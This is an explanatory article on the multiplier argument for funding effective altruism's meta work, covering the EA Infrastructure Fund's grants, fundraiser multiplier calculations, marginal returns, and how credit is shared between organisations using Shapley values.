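# The multiplier argument for funding effective altruism's community and infrastructure

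## What does the EA Infrastructure Fund say a donation multiplies?

Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Much of what they fund is direct work on a problem, such as distributing bednets against malaria or researching the safety of artificial intelligence. They also fund meta work, which brings people, money or knowledge to direct work, as when a student group steers graduates towards useful charities or an organisation raises money for bednets. The multiplier argument holds that a dollar spent on meta work can do more good than a dollar spent on direct work, because it draws in other people's dollars and working years.

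The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund is a grantmaker built around the multiplier argument. It uses "infrastructure" to mean meta work. Donors pool their money, and a few fund managers decide which applicants receive it.

### History and money

In *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017), the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity based in Oxford, proposed a set of funds for people who wanted to give effectively but found it hard to choose where. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, described the four original funds in *Introducing EA Funds*: global development, animal welfare, the long-term future, and the effective altruism community. Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker, managed the community fund. EA Funds later called it the Meta Fund, then renamed it the EA Infrastructure Fund in 2020 after a trademark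 claim. In *The EA Meta Fund is now the EA Infrastructure Fund*, EA Funds told donors that the fund's scope would stay the same. EA Funds spent some years apart from CEA and merged back into it in 2025.

Between the start of 2020 and December 2023, the fund made 499 grants worth about $18.9 million, or nearly $5 million a year, according to Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds at the time, and his colleague Linch Zhang (2023). *Marginal funding at EAIF*, by fund manager Harri Besceli (2025), reports that this fell to 40 grants worth $1.4 million in 2024. By late 2025 the fund had made 34 grants that year worth $2.4 million, with $2.8 million expected for the full year. This brings the total since 2020 to roughly $23 million.

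The drop came as Open Philanthropy reduced its role. In 2023 it replaced its direct grants to the fund with a temporary match of two dollars for each dollar from other donors, and its employees gave up their leadership positions at the fund. These changes made the fund more dependent on individual donors. Besceli calculated that repeating the 2025 level in 2026 would take $1.9 million in new donations. No total for 2026 seems to be public yet.

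### Talent, capital and knowledge

EA Funds' page *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* says the fund aims to give projects that use effective altruism's principles more access to talent, capital and knowledge. The fund has made grants toward each of the three.

For talent, the fund gave $233,000 in June 2023 to an anonymous organisation that offers career advice and community building to UK civil servants. That was a sixth of the money in *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund March 2024* (2024), a payout report covering nine and a half months. For capital, it gave $280,265 to Ark Philanthropy, a start-up that advises very wealthy people on their giving, for salaries and running costs. For knowledge, it approved $168,000 for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, to improve a model that compares the cost-effectiveness of work on different causes. The fund's managers worried that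 some of the model's default values lacked a principled basis. They considered the grant unlikely to succeed, but valuable if large funders used the model to allocate money.

Multiplication is easiest to picture with capital, and the organisations that publish multipliers are mostly fundraisers. But only 9% of the fund's 2024 grant money went to projects that raise donations. Services such as coaching and office space received 29%, effective altruism groups 26%, research 18% and content such as podcasts 11%. For most of its spending, the fund has to argue that a meetup or a piece of research eventually leads to good in the world, which involves more steps than passing a donation through a fundraiser.

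### The argument in four premises

A fuller version of the argument, on the charity funding site Manifund, uses a hypothetical example. A $100,000 donation to a very effective direct charity saves 15 lives. The same sum given to a meta charity raises another $1,000,000 for that direct charity. If each extra dollar does as much good as a dollar of the direct donation, the money raised saves 150 lives.

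EA Funds makes its case informally and does not list premises. The premises below are a reconstruction of what the argument needs.

1. Direct work is short of people, money or knowledge, so more of them would mean more good done.
2. A grant to meta work brings in more than the grant costs.
3. The gain would not have come anyway.
4. The gain goes to work at least as good as what the donor would otherwise have funded.

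The claim that the gain would not have come anyway is about counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the actor had not acted. If a fundraiser raises $1,000 from someone who would have given it anyway, the fundraiser's counterfactual impact is zero.

The quality requirement is stricter than necessary, because a large enough gain can make up for weaker work. Suppose half of Manifund's million would have arrived without the meta charity, and the other half goes to charities half as good as the donor's own choice. The million is then worth $250,000 to that donor, so the gift still does two and a half times as much good as giving directly, instead of ten times.

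Commenters on Parikh and Zhang's post discussed how much weaker the work can be. One imagined start-up funding for a new charity that then attracts $1 million a year from donors who would otherwise have given it to nearly useless causes. If the charity does half as much good per dollar as those recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, the result is equivalent to giving GiveWell's picks about $500,000 a year. Another commenter replied that GiveWell's charities also attract outside money, and that a charity better than 98% of the rest may still fall far short of the very best. The shortage of people also has to be shown separately for each cause. The same commenter doubted that global health has such a shortage in the relevant sense, since most of the jobs open to people in rich countries, especially junior ones, looked unexciting.

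### One grant, worked through

The fund's page lists a $50,000 grant from late 2024 to Rethink Wellbeing among those with "outstanding outcomes". Rethink Wellbeing runs online mental health courses for people in effective altruism. The grant's description equates the gains in wellbeing and productivity for about 175 participants with roughly 30 full-time workers a year. At that rate, an extra year of work would cost about $1,700, which would be very cheap. Each participant would have to gain, on average, about 17% of a working year.

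The 30 probably comes from a footnote in *Rethink Wellbeing* (2024), an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The calculation there is 8 extra hours a week times 150 people, divided by a 40-hour week. With 175 people, the result is 35. The figure was a forecast for 2025, so its placement under outcomes is odd.

The 8 hours come from a survey of one course, which its organisers reported in *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* (2024). Of the 59 people who started, eight dropped out and three skipped the week-12 questionnaire, which left 48 who rated themselves before and after. On average they worked 2.7 more hours a week. They also judged themselves about 19% more productive while working, which Rethink Wellbeing converted into the other 5.2 hours. When it put a dollar value on the gain, it assumed the improvement would last a full year.

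Changing one assumption at a time, with 150 participants and the same $50,000, gives these results:

| Assumption | Worker-years gained | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast as published | 30 | $1,700 |
| People who left or skipped the survey gained nothing | 24 | $2,000 |
| Only extra hours actually worked count | 10 | $4,900 |
| The gain lasts 12 weeks out of 48 | 7.5 | $6,700 |

All three discounts together leave about two worker-years, at about $24,000 each. Even then, a worker-year costs less than most salaries, provided the course caused the improvement.

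The evidence there is thin. People tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many would feel better three months later without any course. When Rethink Wellbeing reported its 2023 results, from 42 participants, it warned that the evidence might not be causal and planned a randomised trial for 2024. The study it then registered, the *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of an Online Self-Help Program*, let participants choose among four versions of the programme and had no untreated group. It could show whether one version does better than another, with some risk that different sorts of people picked different versions, but not how participants would have fared without the programme.

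Rethink Wellbeing has since reported about 8 extra hours again for its 2025 participants, who considered about 6 of those hours "impactful". A third course with similar results makes a fluke less likely, but repeating a before-and-after survey doesn't remove its weakness. About a third of past participants were students, who may spend the extra hours on coursework.

It is also unclear how much of any gain the grant caused. Rethink Wellbeing expected fees from 150 paying participants to cover the course's running costs in 2025, and wanted donations so that people could join at a reduced price or for free. Its cost comparison implies a fee of about $550 per person, while $50,000 spread over 175 people is under $300 each. The grant's counterfactual impact is therefore the gain among people who would not have joined at full price, but the published figure counts everyone.

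### The principles-first plan

A whole portfolio is even harder to value than a single $50,000 grant, as Parikh, who was in charge of the fund, had acknowledged by late 2023. He argued in an internal memo, which Zhang turned into the public post, that the fund's ultimate goal was confused. The fund had paid for local groups, podcasts, rationality meetups, global health fundraisers and AI safety retreats, and it had become a catch-all for projects that no other fund clearly covered. Its managers had to decide, for instance, how a career spent helping people alive today compares with one spent protecting future generations. Parikh found it hard to judge whether the fund was doing well, and he thought individual donors would find it harder still because they have less time to investigate than a foundation does.

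As a remedy, he proposed that the fund concentrate on "principles-first" effective altruism, which meant building a community of people who look for the best ways to help, impartially and with attention to how many are affected, without deciding in advance which cause is best. The fund would pay for research that compares causes, groups and projects that spread this way of thinking, and tools that help people reason well.

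Groups devoted to a single cause, such as AI safety, animal welfare or global health, fell outside that scope. Parikh wanted meta work tied to one cause to be handled by a fund that specialises in it, such as the Long-Term Future Fund for AI safety, so that managers could develop expertise and other funders could see which gaps to fill. He did not claim that these groups were less valuable. He also thought the movement had drifted towards recruitment and away from being a place where thoughtful people notice new problems, and he was keen on university groups that do more than funnel students into AI safety. The plan left a gap in global health because the matching fund was not taking applications. Zhang agreed that this was the most important short-term problem.

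Parikh proposed to watch several measures:

- how many people use effective altruism's principles in large life decisions
- how many can explain the main disagreements between its causes
- how many hold jobs that do substantial good by the lights of several moral views
- how many take a meaningful part in the community
- the quality of discussion on its forums
- the calibre of people at its conferences

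He expected these to improve if the fund was working well, but did not want to optimise for them directly. None of them measures return per dollar, so all six could rise even if the fund did less good than the same money spent on bednets.

The fund adopted the planned focus, but the timetable had also called for sharper metrics and a new chair in early 2024. Later that year, Parikh was still chair, and Harri Besceli wrote in *Brief updates on EAIF* that the team was happy with the focus and was not prioritizing defining it further. Besceli worked about 20 hours a week on the fund, and the other managers worked about five. The fund did not keep strictly to its focus, since 6% of the 2024 money still went to community building for particular causes or career paths.

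In the EA Infrastructure Fund's March 2024 payout report, Zhang had already pointed to a drawback of the new focus. Commenting on a grant that freed the philosopher Richard Chappell from teaching one course, Zhang wrote that the benefits of such work are spread widely and hard to trace, and that this may come with a principles-first approach. The plan was meant to make the fund easier to assess, but it may have moved the fund towards grants like this one, whose effects are especially hard to measure.

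By late 2025 the fund managers were Besceli and Jamie Harris. In spring 2026 CEA published *Head of the EA Infrastructure Fund*, an advertisement for a full-time leader who would report to Loic Watine, the director of EA Funds. CEA invited candidates' views on which kinds of grants the fund should favour and how it should position itself among other funders, so the fund's purpose was open to question again more than two years after Parikh's memo.

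### What the fund has measured

The fund does not appear to have published a multiplier for itself, but it has published rough estimates for single grants. For a shared office in Amsterdam, the managers valued each hour worked there at €50 and estimated the impact at about €30,000. The fund's $23,000 covered about 40% of the cost, so the estimate is higher than the grant but well below the full cost. For a conference in Sweden costing $92 per person, they reasoned that the grant was more cost-effective than a further donation to CEA, which runs larger and more expensive conferences. They added that donations to the fund itself were probably not much more cost-effective than donations to CEA. The fund and CEA both support meta work, so that comparison doesn't show whether donating to either is more cost-effective than funding direct work.

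In 2024 Besceli announced that Alex Barry was evaluating how valuable the fund's past grants had been, how unevenly that value was spread, and what concrete results the grants had produced. The team planned to publish a version of the evaluation. Besceli's fundraising post of late 2025 includes no results from it.

EA Funds lists several reasons a donor might give elsewhere. They may disagree with the managers' views, find the case for meta charities unconvincing, want to back only a few chosen meta charities, or prefer to help others directly, "with as little ambiguity as possible". Disagreement with the managers is an important reason here, because the EA Infrastructure Fund told donors in 2023 that grantmakers try to judge each application by their own subjective worldviews. Giving What We Can says on its *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* page that it accepts donations for the fund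 but no longer recommends it, because it has examined EA Funds' grantmaking on animal welfare and global catastrophic risks but not yet the infrastructure grants.

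## How is a multiplier calculated, and does it hold for the next dollar?

In its simplest form, a fundraiser's multiplier is the money it raises divided by the funding it receives. The figures below show how much the result depends on choices in the calculation, though they come from fundraisers and don't measure the EA Infrastructure Fund's grants.

### From 10 to 2.4

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has a method for deciding which fundraisers deserve support. Flynn-Do (2022), in *Giving Multipliers*, breaks it into three factors:

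net multiplier = gross multiplier × labour factor × quality factor

The gross multiplier is the amount a fundraiser brings in that would not otherwise have been donated, divided by its operating expenses. In Flynn-Do's hypothetical example, a fundraiser spends $10 and brings in $100 of such donations, so its gross multiplier is 10.

The labour factor accounts for what the staff could have done instead. Someone who cares about doing good could perhaps take a better-paid job and donate the extra, and the fundraiser's accounts don't show those lost donations. Founders Pledge counts only staff who have signed Giving What We Can's pledge to donate 10% of their income, as a rough sign that they would do something useful elsewhere. It assumes each of them gives up good worth twice their wages. If seven in ten staff have signed, each dollar of wages also means 0.7 × 2 = $1.40 of good given up. The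 total cost is then $2.40, and the labour factor is 1/2.4, or about 0.42.

The quality factor is the average weight of the charities that receive the money, based on how much each receives. A charity that meets Founders Pledge's standard gets a weight of 1. For work that helps people alive today, the standard is about five times the cost-effectiveness of GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households. Of the $100 in the example, $30 goes to programmes with a weight of 1, $50 to programmes at 0.5 and $20 to programmes at 0.1. This is equivalent to giving $57 to programmes that meet the standard, so the factor is 0.57.

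Multiplying the three gives 10 × 0.42 × 0.57, or about 2.4. This is about a quarter of the headline figure, even though the fundraiser did bring in the $100.

The result depends heavily on the labour assumption. With no opportunity cost, the example would end at a multiplier of 5.7, and with an opportunity cost of four times wages, it would end at 1.5. Flynn-Do is quite uncertain about this assumption, since some people could earn far more elsewhere and others may have chosen fundraising because they are best at it. Estimates made this way could easily be off by a factor of two or three, so the true value behind the estimate of 2.4 could be as low as 0.8 or as high as 7. For this reason, Founders Pledge publishes only broad categories.

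### When a fundraiser is worth funding

Whether 2.4 is good enough depends partly on what other donors do. Suppose a charity can use $100, and a foundation will cover whatever is missing. If a donor gives the charity $50, it still ends up with $100, and the foundation has $50 more to spend elsewhere. The real effect of the gift is whatever the foundation does with that $50. This is funding displacement, which people in effective altruism also call funging.

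Flynn-Do treats all the funders who want to do the most good as a single agent with one budget. That agent funds the best projects first and works down the list until the money runs out. The best project still unfunded is the bar. When a fundraiser brings outside money to a project above the bar, the shared budget no longer has to cover that project, and the freed money goes to the one at the bar. Each dollar raised this way therefore does as much good as a dollar given to the project at the bar, however good the charity that received it.

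Call the dollars raised per dollar spent M, and the recipients' cost-effectiveness relative to the bar r. The test for funding is then:

- if the recipients are at least as good as the bar (r ≥ 1), M must be at least 1
- if they are worse than the bar (r < 1), M must be at least 1/r

A fundraiser whose recipients are half as good as the bar has to raise $2 per dollar spent, and one whose recipients are a fifth as good has to raise $5. A fundraiser whose recipients are better than the bar still has to raise $1. Raising 60 cents for a charity twice as good as the bar appears to create $1.20 of value, but displacement reduces that to 60 cents, so the fundraiser fails. The net multiplier already includes quality, so it only has to reach 1.

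The model depends on several assumptions that aren't true. One is that funders agree about which projects are best, have the same information and can fund the same things. Another is that each dollar given displaces a dollar from other donors, but a first gift sometimes attracts other donors, and a popular charity sometimes ends up with more money than it can use.

Flynn-Do also assumes that the money raised would otherwise have done almost no good, and this one flatters fundraisers. If the $100 in the example would have gone to charities 0.3 times as good as the bar, the multiplier drops from 2.4 to 1.1. Donors who already cared about effectiveness are probably the easiest to persuade, and their money is the least likely to have been idle. (Where two fundraisers both reached the same donor, there is also the problem of which one gets the credit.)

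### What fundraisers report

Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, estimated that the organisation caused $6 of donations to highly effective charities for each dollar it spent, with a conservative estimate of $0.90. For 2020–22, Giving What We Can had put these figures at $30 and $9. The *2025 Impact evaluation* gives a best guess of $7 of value per dollar spent, based on $16 million of value at a cost of $2.3 million.

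Most of the value comes from pledges, and Whitfield estimated it in two ways. The first estimate was that existing pledgers gave $19 million in 2023 and 2024 because of Giving What We Can. The second was that new pledgers would give $22 million over their lifetimes for the same reason. The evaluation uses the average of the two. The lifetime estimate starts with the roughly $100,000 that an average pledger gives between signing and retiring. After discounts for delay, for gifts to less effective charities and for gifts people would have made anyway, only $15,000 of this remains, or $6,000 in the conservative version. Only about 30% of pledgers still record donations on the platform five years after signing.

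The best guess discounts future donations by 3.5% a year and the conservative estimate by 5%, so $1,000 given ten years from now counts as about $710 in the first and $610 in the second. This difference explains a small part of the gap between 6 and 0.9, and half of the pledge estimate consists of donations already made, which the discount rate doesn't affect. The rest of the gap comes from using sceptical values for every other input too, such as which charities count as highly effective and how much Giving What We Can influenced its donors.

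Whitfield considers it very unlikely that all the pessimistic values are right at once, and treats 0.9 as a lower bound. That would be more convincing if the errors were independent, but several inputs rest on surveys of pledgers, who may overstate both what they gave and how much the organisation influenced them if they are fond of it. Whitfield did act on unflattering answers, however. The largest donors without a pledge reported very little influence on how much they gave, so the evaluation excludes donors without a pledge who gave $140,000 or more in a year. *Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can*, a re-estimate that places a higher value on each pledge, puts the multiplier between 8.3 and 9.2.

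Giving What We Can also differs from Founders Pledge in subtracting the opportunity cost of staff time from the gains instead of adding it to expenses. For Flynn-Do's imaginary fundraiser, Giving What We Can's method gives (57 − 14)/10, or 4.3, instead of 2.4. The two methods always agree on whether a fundraiser's multiplier exceeds 1, but above 1 they give different numbers for the same fundraiser. Ranking fundraisers by multipliers from different evaluations can therefore be misleading unless the evaluations treat staff time the same way.

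Effective Altruism Australia, which raises money for global health and climate charities, estimates that it moved $9 for each dollar it spent on fundraising, donation processing and outreach in 2025, or $5 on conservative assumptions. This estimate covers only 2025, while its previous one covered three years.

As evidence that it influences donors, it cites a December 2025 experiment in which some visitors to its donation form saw a calculator showing the impact of their gift. Those who saw the calculator gave 937 Australian dollars more on average, and this increase made up 70% of their average gift, so the others must have given about 400 dollars each. A tripling is a surprisingly large effect for a calculator, and a few large gifts in one group could have produced it. Even if the effect is real, it applies only to how much people give once they have reached the form, and only to a small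 subset of donations.

The estimates are also less independent than they look. Effective Altruism Australia based its calculation on Giving What We Can's toolkit, and its chief executive used to run Giving What We Can's marketing. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Australia* discloses that Sjir Hoeijmakers, Giving What We Can's chief executive, previously worked on multipliers at Founders Pledge and contributed to its evaluation of the Australian group. Similar results from these organizations therefore aren't separate confirmations, though these ties don't make the numbers wrong.

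### Average and marginal returns

In Flynn-Do's test, M is the marginal multiplier, the return on the money a donor is about to add. The figures above are averages over everything a fundraiser spent. Whitfield warns donors that the marginal return is probably lower than the average.

Estimates of the marginal return vary widely depending on which periods are compared. Giving What We Can's yearly costs were about 2.5 times as high in 2023–24 as in 2020–22, an increase of very roughly $1.2 million, while the yearly value of donations already made rose only from $9.3 million to $9.6 million. That is about 30 cents for each extra dollar. Between 2023–24 and 2025, yearly spending rose from about $2 million to $2.3 million and yearly value from about $12 million to $16 million, which is more than $10 for each extra dollar.

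Neither number is usable. Spending in the first period included the one-off costs of becoming a separate organisation and recruitment that would bring results later. The second comparison uses figures from before and after the model was revised, and a good year for pledges may have had causes other than spending.

Rohin Shah, who then helped coordinate local effective altruism groups, argued that the marginal return should be well below the average. A charity that only distributes bednets will do much the same with its next dollar as with its last. A fundraising organization does many different things, and a sensible one pays for the most productive first, so its next dollar goes to the least productive. Giving What We Can claimed at the time an average return of 104 to 1, or 6 to 1 on pessimistic assumptions. Shah would not have been surprised if, on the pessimistic assumptions, the next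 dollar raised less than a dollar. He still thought that most meta charities should get more money than they had.

The reply is that activities share fixed costs. Once a fundraiser has paid for its website, each new campaign can use it for free. Shah also raised this point but guessed that it mattered less than the differences between activities.

An example from a later debate on the EA Forum shows how it could matter more. A fundraiser in Antarctica can buy a basic website for £10,000, after which each £1 of advertising raises £4, or a better one for £100,000, after which each £1 raises £6. With a budget of £200,000, it should buy the basic website and will raise £760,000, or 3.8 times its budget. With £500,000, it should buy the better one and will raise £2.4 million, or 4.8 times its budget. The extra £300,000 raises about £5.50 per £1, which is more than the average at either size. But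 upgrading only makes sense with a budget above £280,000, so a donor who adds £1,000 to the smaller budget mostly buys more advertising that raises £4 per £1.

Some evidence supports the reply. The Life You Can Save, a fundraiser named after a book by the philosopher Peter Singer, reported multipliers between 9 and 13 from 2016 to 2019 while its expenses more than tripled. If those figures are right, returns can't have fallen steeply. However, the fundraiser mostly counted donations that people said it had influenced, with little further adjustment, and effective altruism as a whole was growing in those years.

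*GWWC's Giving Multiplier*, by the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), is one of the few attempts at a marginal estimate. CEARCH projected that an extra dollar for Giving What We Can (GWWC) in 2025 would raise about $13. It allowed for diminishing returns by dividing the budget into tenths and assuming that the first tenth produces 10 units of impact, the second produces 9, and so on down to 1, for a total of 55. CEARCH expected other donors to cover 70% of the budget, so a new donor would be paying for the last three tenths, which produce 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 units, or 11% of the impact. A dollar in that part of the budget therefore produces a bit more than a third as much impact as the average dollar.

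CEARCH's researcher called this curve "definitely not scientific", although Giving What We Can's own guess for the same share was close, at 10%. The multiplier ranged from 0 with all the pessimistic inputs to 100 with all the optimistic ones. The estimate of 13 also fits badly with Giving What We Can's later figure of 7 for its average multiplier in 2025, because the marginal return must be lower than the average if returns diminish.

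Applying CEARCH's curve to that 7 gives more cautious figures. The discount rate also matters, because all the effects of a new donation lie in the future. A reader found that a discount rate of about 10% reduced CEARCH's estimate, which was 14 at the time, to 8. The last column applies the same proportional reduction.

| Part of the budget | Share of the impact | Return per dollar | Return at a 10% discount rate |
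|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100% | 7 | 4 |
| Last 30% | 11% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Last 10% | 2% | 1.3 | 0.7 |

These illustrations rely on a guess about the shape of the curve, but they show that the average multiplier can be 7 when the next dollar barely breaks even or fails to.

### Why large donors have not filled the gap

A reader on the EA Forum argued that if the next dollar to a fundraiser does more good than a dollar to bednets, a wealthy donor should have noticed. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds both health charities and the groups that raise money for them. If it balanced the two well, it would support fundraisers until their marginal multiplier fell to about 1. GiveWell also has several donors who give more than $5 million a year, any of whom could have covered Giving What We Can's entire 2025 cost of $2.3 million.

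A lack of money is clearly not the obstacle. GiveWell has announced that Coefficient Giving will raise its near-term commitment for GiveWell's grants to $1 billion. According to Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026), the organization's fund for fundraisers, careers groups and similar work granted just over $30 million in total between 2022 and early 2026.

The best-documented explanation for these funding gaps is that Coefficient Giving deliberately limits its share of an organisation's budget. In its 2026 call for applications, *RFP on Effective Giving*, it aims to provide at most 50% of the operating funds of established organisations and a larger share for new ones. It had earlier supplied around 70% of Giving What We Can's funding. A staff member explained in the discussion of CEARCH's estimate that both sides wanted that share to fall, so that Giving What We Can would have a wider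 range of donors and Coefficient Giving would have money for other groups. A funding gap at a capped organisation is therefore weak evidence about its returns.

The cap may also increase the effect of an outside gift, since each dollar from another donor can allow Coefficient Giving to give one more. Crediting the donor with both dollars could overstate the gift's effect, because Coefficient Giving would otherwise have spent its dollar on something else.

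Coefficient Giving also turns down some projects that it expects to return more than 1. In its 2025 funding round, it gave $1.57 million to 11 groups, with an expected average return of about 4.3. It typically passed on borderline proposals, with expected returns of perhaps 1.5 to 2.5, if it would take three years or more to learn whether they could do better. This is a sensible margin of safety when estimates can be off by a factor of two or three, though it leaves some fundraisers with a multiplier above 1 unfunded.

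But the cap is one funder's policy, and other wealthy donors don't have to follow it. High discount rates might partly explain why they haven't provided the funding. A 10% rate could make a fundraiser with a marginal return of 1.3 not worth funding, but not one with a marginal return of 5. Donors who expect AI to change the world within a few years may care only about money that arrives before then, which would make a pledge that pays out over decades worth much less to them.

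Reluctance to fund meta work probably plays a part too. Donors on the forum have said that paying a fundraiser's salaries lacks the warm glow of helping someone directly, that they distrust multipliers that organisations calculate for themselves, and that a close-knit community invites conflicts of interest. But this is anecdotal, and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers defend the cap by saying that established fundraisers can find individual donors more easily than careers groups can.

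Some organisations may not want to grow faster. After the 2025 round, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker in charge reported that most of the groups asked about scaling further were cautious and wanted to reach certain milestones first. An extra dollar to such a group might go unspent for a while.

The last possibility is that marginal returns really are close to 1. Coefficient Giving estimates that the fundraisers it supports moved about $300 million in 2025, at an average return of 5 to 6. It accepts that extra dollars may return less than early ones did, but expects even its most mature grantees to stay well above its threshold as they grow. It lists how far fundraising can expand before returns fall steeply as an open question. Its grantmakers mostly rely on averages, partly because they often provide 70% to 100% of a newer group's budget. Using the average is reasonable for a funder deciding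 whether a group should exist at all, but it may not apply to a donor who tops up the last tenth of an established group's budget. The cap gives that donor one less reason to expect a low return, but no reason to expect a high one.

Better evidence may come from Giving What We Can, which is spending more in 2026. A multiplier well below 7 for that year would suggest that the extra money achieved less per dollar than the rest. In the discussion of *GWWC’s 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)*, Giving What We Can's researcher agreed that the 2026 figure would help, but cautioned that returns may lag behind spending. One reader thought the results might not appear before the 2028 report.

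## Can several organisations claim the same result?

Evaluators calculate multipliers one organisation at a time, but a donor may have dealt with several. In *Triple counting impact in EA*, Joey Savoie (2018) imagined a donor who hears of effective altruism through Charity Science, Savoie's own organisation. The donor reads blog posts by Giving What We Can and The Life You Can Save, signs a pledge with each, and then gives $1,000 to GiveWell. If each of the four organisations spent $500 on reaching the donor, each can report a return of 2 to 1, even though together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

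Savoie compared this with the World Health Organization in the 1990s, where separate teams estimated deaths from separate diseases. In one poor country, the figures for malaria, diarrhoea, tuberculosis and measles alone came to more than the total number of deaths. This proved that somebody had miscounted, because each death was supposed to be counted only once. But a donation may have needed several organisations, so claims that add up to more than 100% don't prove that any of them is wrong.

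### Why each claim can be true

John Halstead, who worked at Founders Pledge, argued this in reply to Savoie. In his example, Darren gives $1 million to effective charities over a lifetime, and Giving What We Can moves nobody's money but Darren's. Neither would have achieved anything without the other. There are three comparisons to make:

- without Giving What We Can, Darren gives nothing, so the organisation's counterfactual impact is $1 million
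- without Darren, Giving What We Can moves nothing, so Darren's counterfactual impact is $1 million
- without either of them, the charities also miss out on $1 million, so their joint impact is $1 million

Each comparison uses a different alternative world, so the first two answers need not add up to the third, and adding them is a mistake.

So all four of Savoie's organisations could be right, but only if the donor needed every one of them. If any three would have been enough, none of them was necessary, and all four claims are false.

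Even if the claims are true, the four spent $1,000 more than they raised. Another commenter on Savoie's post imagined two donors, Anna and Bob, with $600 each. They can give $1,200 to bednets, or they can fund two fundraisers who together persuade a third person to give $1,000. If Anna assumes Bob will fund one fundraiser, her $600 for the other seems to raise $1,000. If Bob reasons the same way, bednets get $200 less than if both had given directly. Halstead agreed that donors in this position should coordinate.

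### One grant or the pair

In a simpler version from the same discussion, GiveWell spends $6 on research and The Life You Can Save spends $6 on outreach that uses it. Together they raise $10, but they would raise nothing if either the research or the outreach were missing.

If the research is certain to happen, a donor who pays only for the outreach spends $6 to produce $10, a gain of $4. A donor who pays for both spends $12 to produce the same $10, a loss of $2. Both calculations are correct, but the first leaves out the cost of the research because that donor can't change it.

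If two donors, one behind each organisation, repeat these grants every year, each sees a gain of $4 that they would lose by quitting alone. Together they lose $2 a year, although neither donor's own calculation shows this, and they can avoid the loss only if both stop.

It is harder to know what to do when the research isn't certain and the outreach grant would cause GiveWell to go ahead with it. The donor then has to consider where GiveWell's $6 comes from. Halstead worked through the possibilities:

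- if it comes from someone who would otherwise have spent it on something nearly worthless, the donor's $6 still brings in about $10
- if it comes from someone who would have given it to GiveWell's charities anyway, the donor's $6 brings in only $4, which is worse than giving the $6 directly
- if GiveWell takes it from another research project that would have raised $9, the donor's $6 brings in $1

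A funder that can pay for both halves should assess them together. The commenter who proposed the example suggested that EA Funds might estimate the cost-effectiveness of a whole portfolio, and Halstead agreed that adding up the impacts of its separate grants would be a mistake. This matters for the EA Infrastructure Fund because it might pay for a student group, a podcast and coaching that all help the same student into a useful job. Adding up the impacts of those three grants could count one career three times.

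The same commenter doubted that two organisations are often both completely necessary. Without GiveWell's research, The Life You Can Save would have promoted something else. If that had raised $7, the research would have added only $3 at a cost of $6, and an ordinary evaluation would have shown the loss.

### Dividing the total

Some people want to divide the result using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory whose shares always add up to the total. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, explain it with two farmers who can lift a rock only together. The farmer who arrives first can't lift it alone, so the one who arrives second is credited with the whole lift. The Shapley value averages each farmer's contribution over both orders of arrival, so each gets half.

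In the research and outreach example, the organisation that comes first spends $6 and raises nothing, a loss of $6. The one that comes second spends $6 and makes the $10 possible, a gain of $4. Each is equally likely to come first, so each organisation's share is (−6 + 4)/2, a loss of $1. The two shares add up to the true loss of $2.

For any number of contributors n, the share of contributor i is:

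share of i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that excludes i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of members in S, and v(S) is the value S would produce by itself. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With two contributors, this fraction is always one half.

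In *Shapley values*, Nuño Sempere argues that people should use the Shapley value instead of counterfactual impact. It is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, someone who adds nothing to any group gets nothing, and the shares from two separate projects can be added together. Counterfactual impacts can add up to less than the total as well as more. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so neither had any counterfactual impact on its invention, while the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

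Sempere also thinks that the rule leads to better joint decisions. Suppose that twenty people can each be an indispensable part of a project worth 100, or can each do a separate project worth 10. In the joint project, each person's counterfactual impact is 100, so all twenty may choose it and produce 100 between them. Their Shapley shares are only 5 each, which points them to the separate projects and a total of 200. (Rohin Shah gave a similar example with two donors.)

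The Shapley value has some use in negotiations too. In 2014, GiveWell described a donor who planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity GiveWell recommended. GiveWell thought SCI should receive $6 million in total, while the donor preferred $8 million. If GiveWell allowed for the gift, it would recommend that other donors give SCI $1 million less, and SCI would gain nothing. If GiveWell didn't know about the gift, SCI would gain the full $1 million. GiveWell chose the midpoint, a gain of $500,000. *Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) found that the Shapley value gives the same answer if the donor had no good alternative use for the money, but that a donor with a better alternative should get more than half.

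### Where the shares mislead

A share can be a poor guide to action. Once the research has been paid for, funding outreach would gain $4, but a funder who looked at outreach's share, a loss of $1, would refuse the grant. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this objection to Sempere's first essay, and Halstead made a similar point about elections. If a single vote decides the result, any one of a million winning voters could have changed it by staying at home, though a natural way to divide the credit gives each of them a millionth.

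Ord suggested treating other people's firm commitments as part of the background and applying the Shapley value only to decisions that are still open. If the research is already committed, the outreach organisation is the only contributor left, and its share is the full $4. Sempere objected that this rewards people for committing first. A donor could promise money to a pet cause early and so draw in money that others would have spent better. David Manheim, in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, added that large funders make these decisions repeatedly, so a commitment that looks fixed this year may depend on what other funders did last year.

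*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a blog post, defends counterfactuals with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Four people can save a hundred lives, but only if all four take part. One of them could instead save fifty lives alone. An equal split credits that person with 25 lives for staying, so leaving looks better, even though fifty fewer lives would be saved overall. The case is a sound objection to equal splitting but not to the Shapley value, which takes account of what each person could do alone and so credits this rescuer with 62.5 lives for staying and 50 for leaving.

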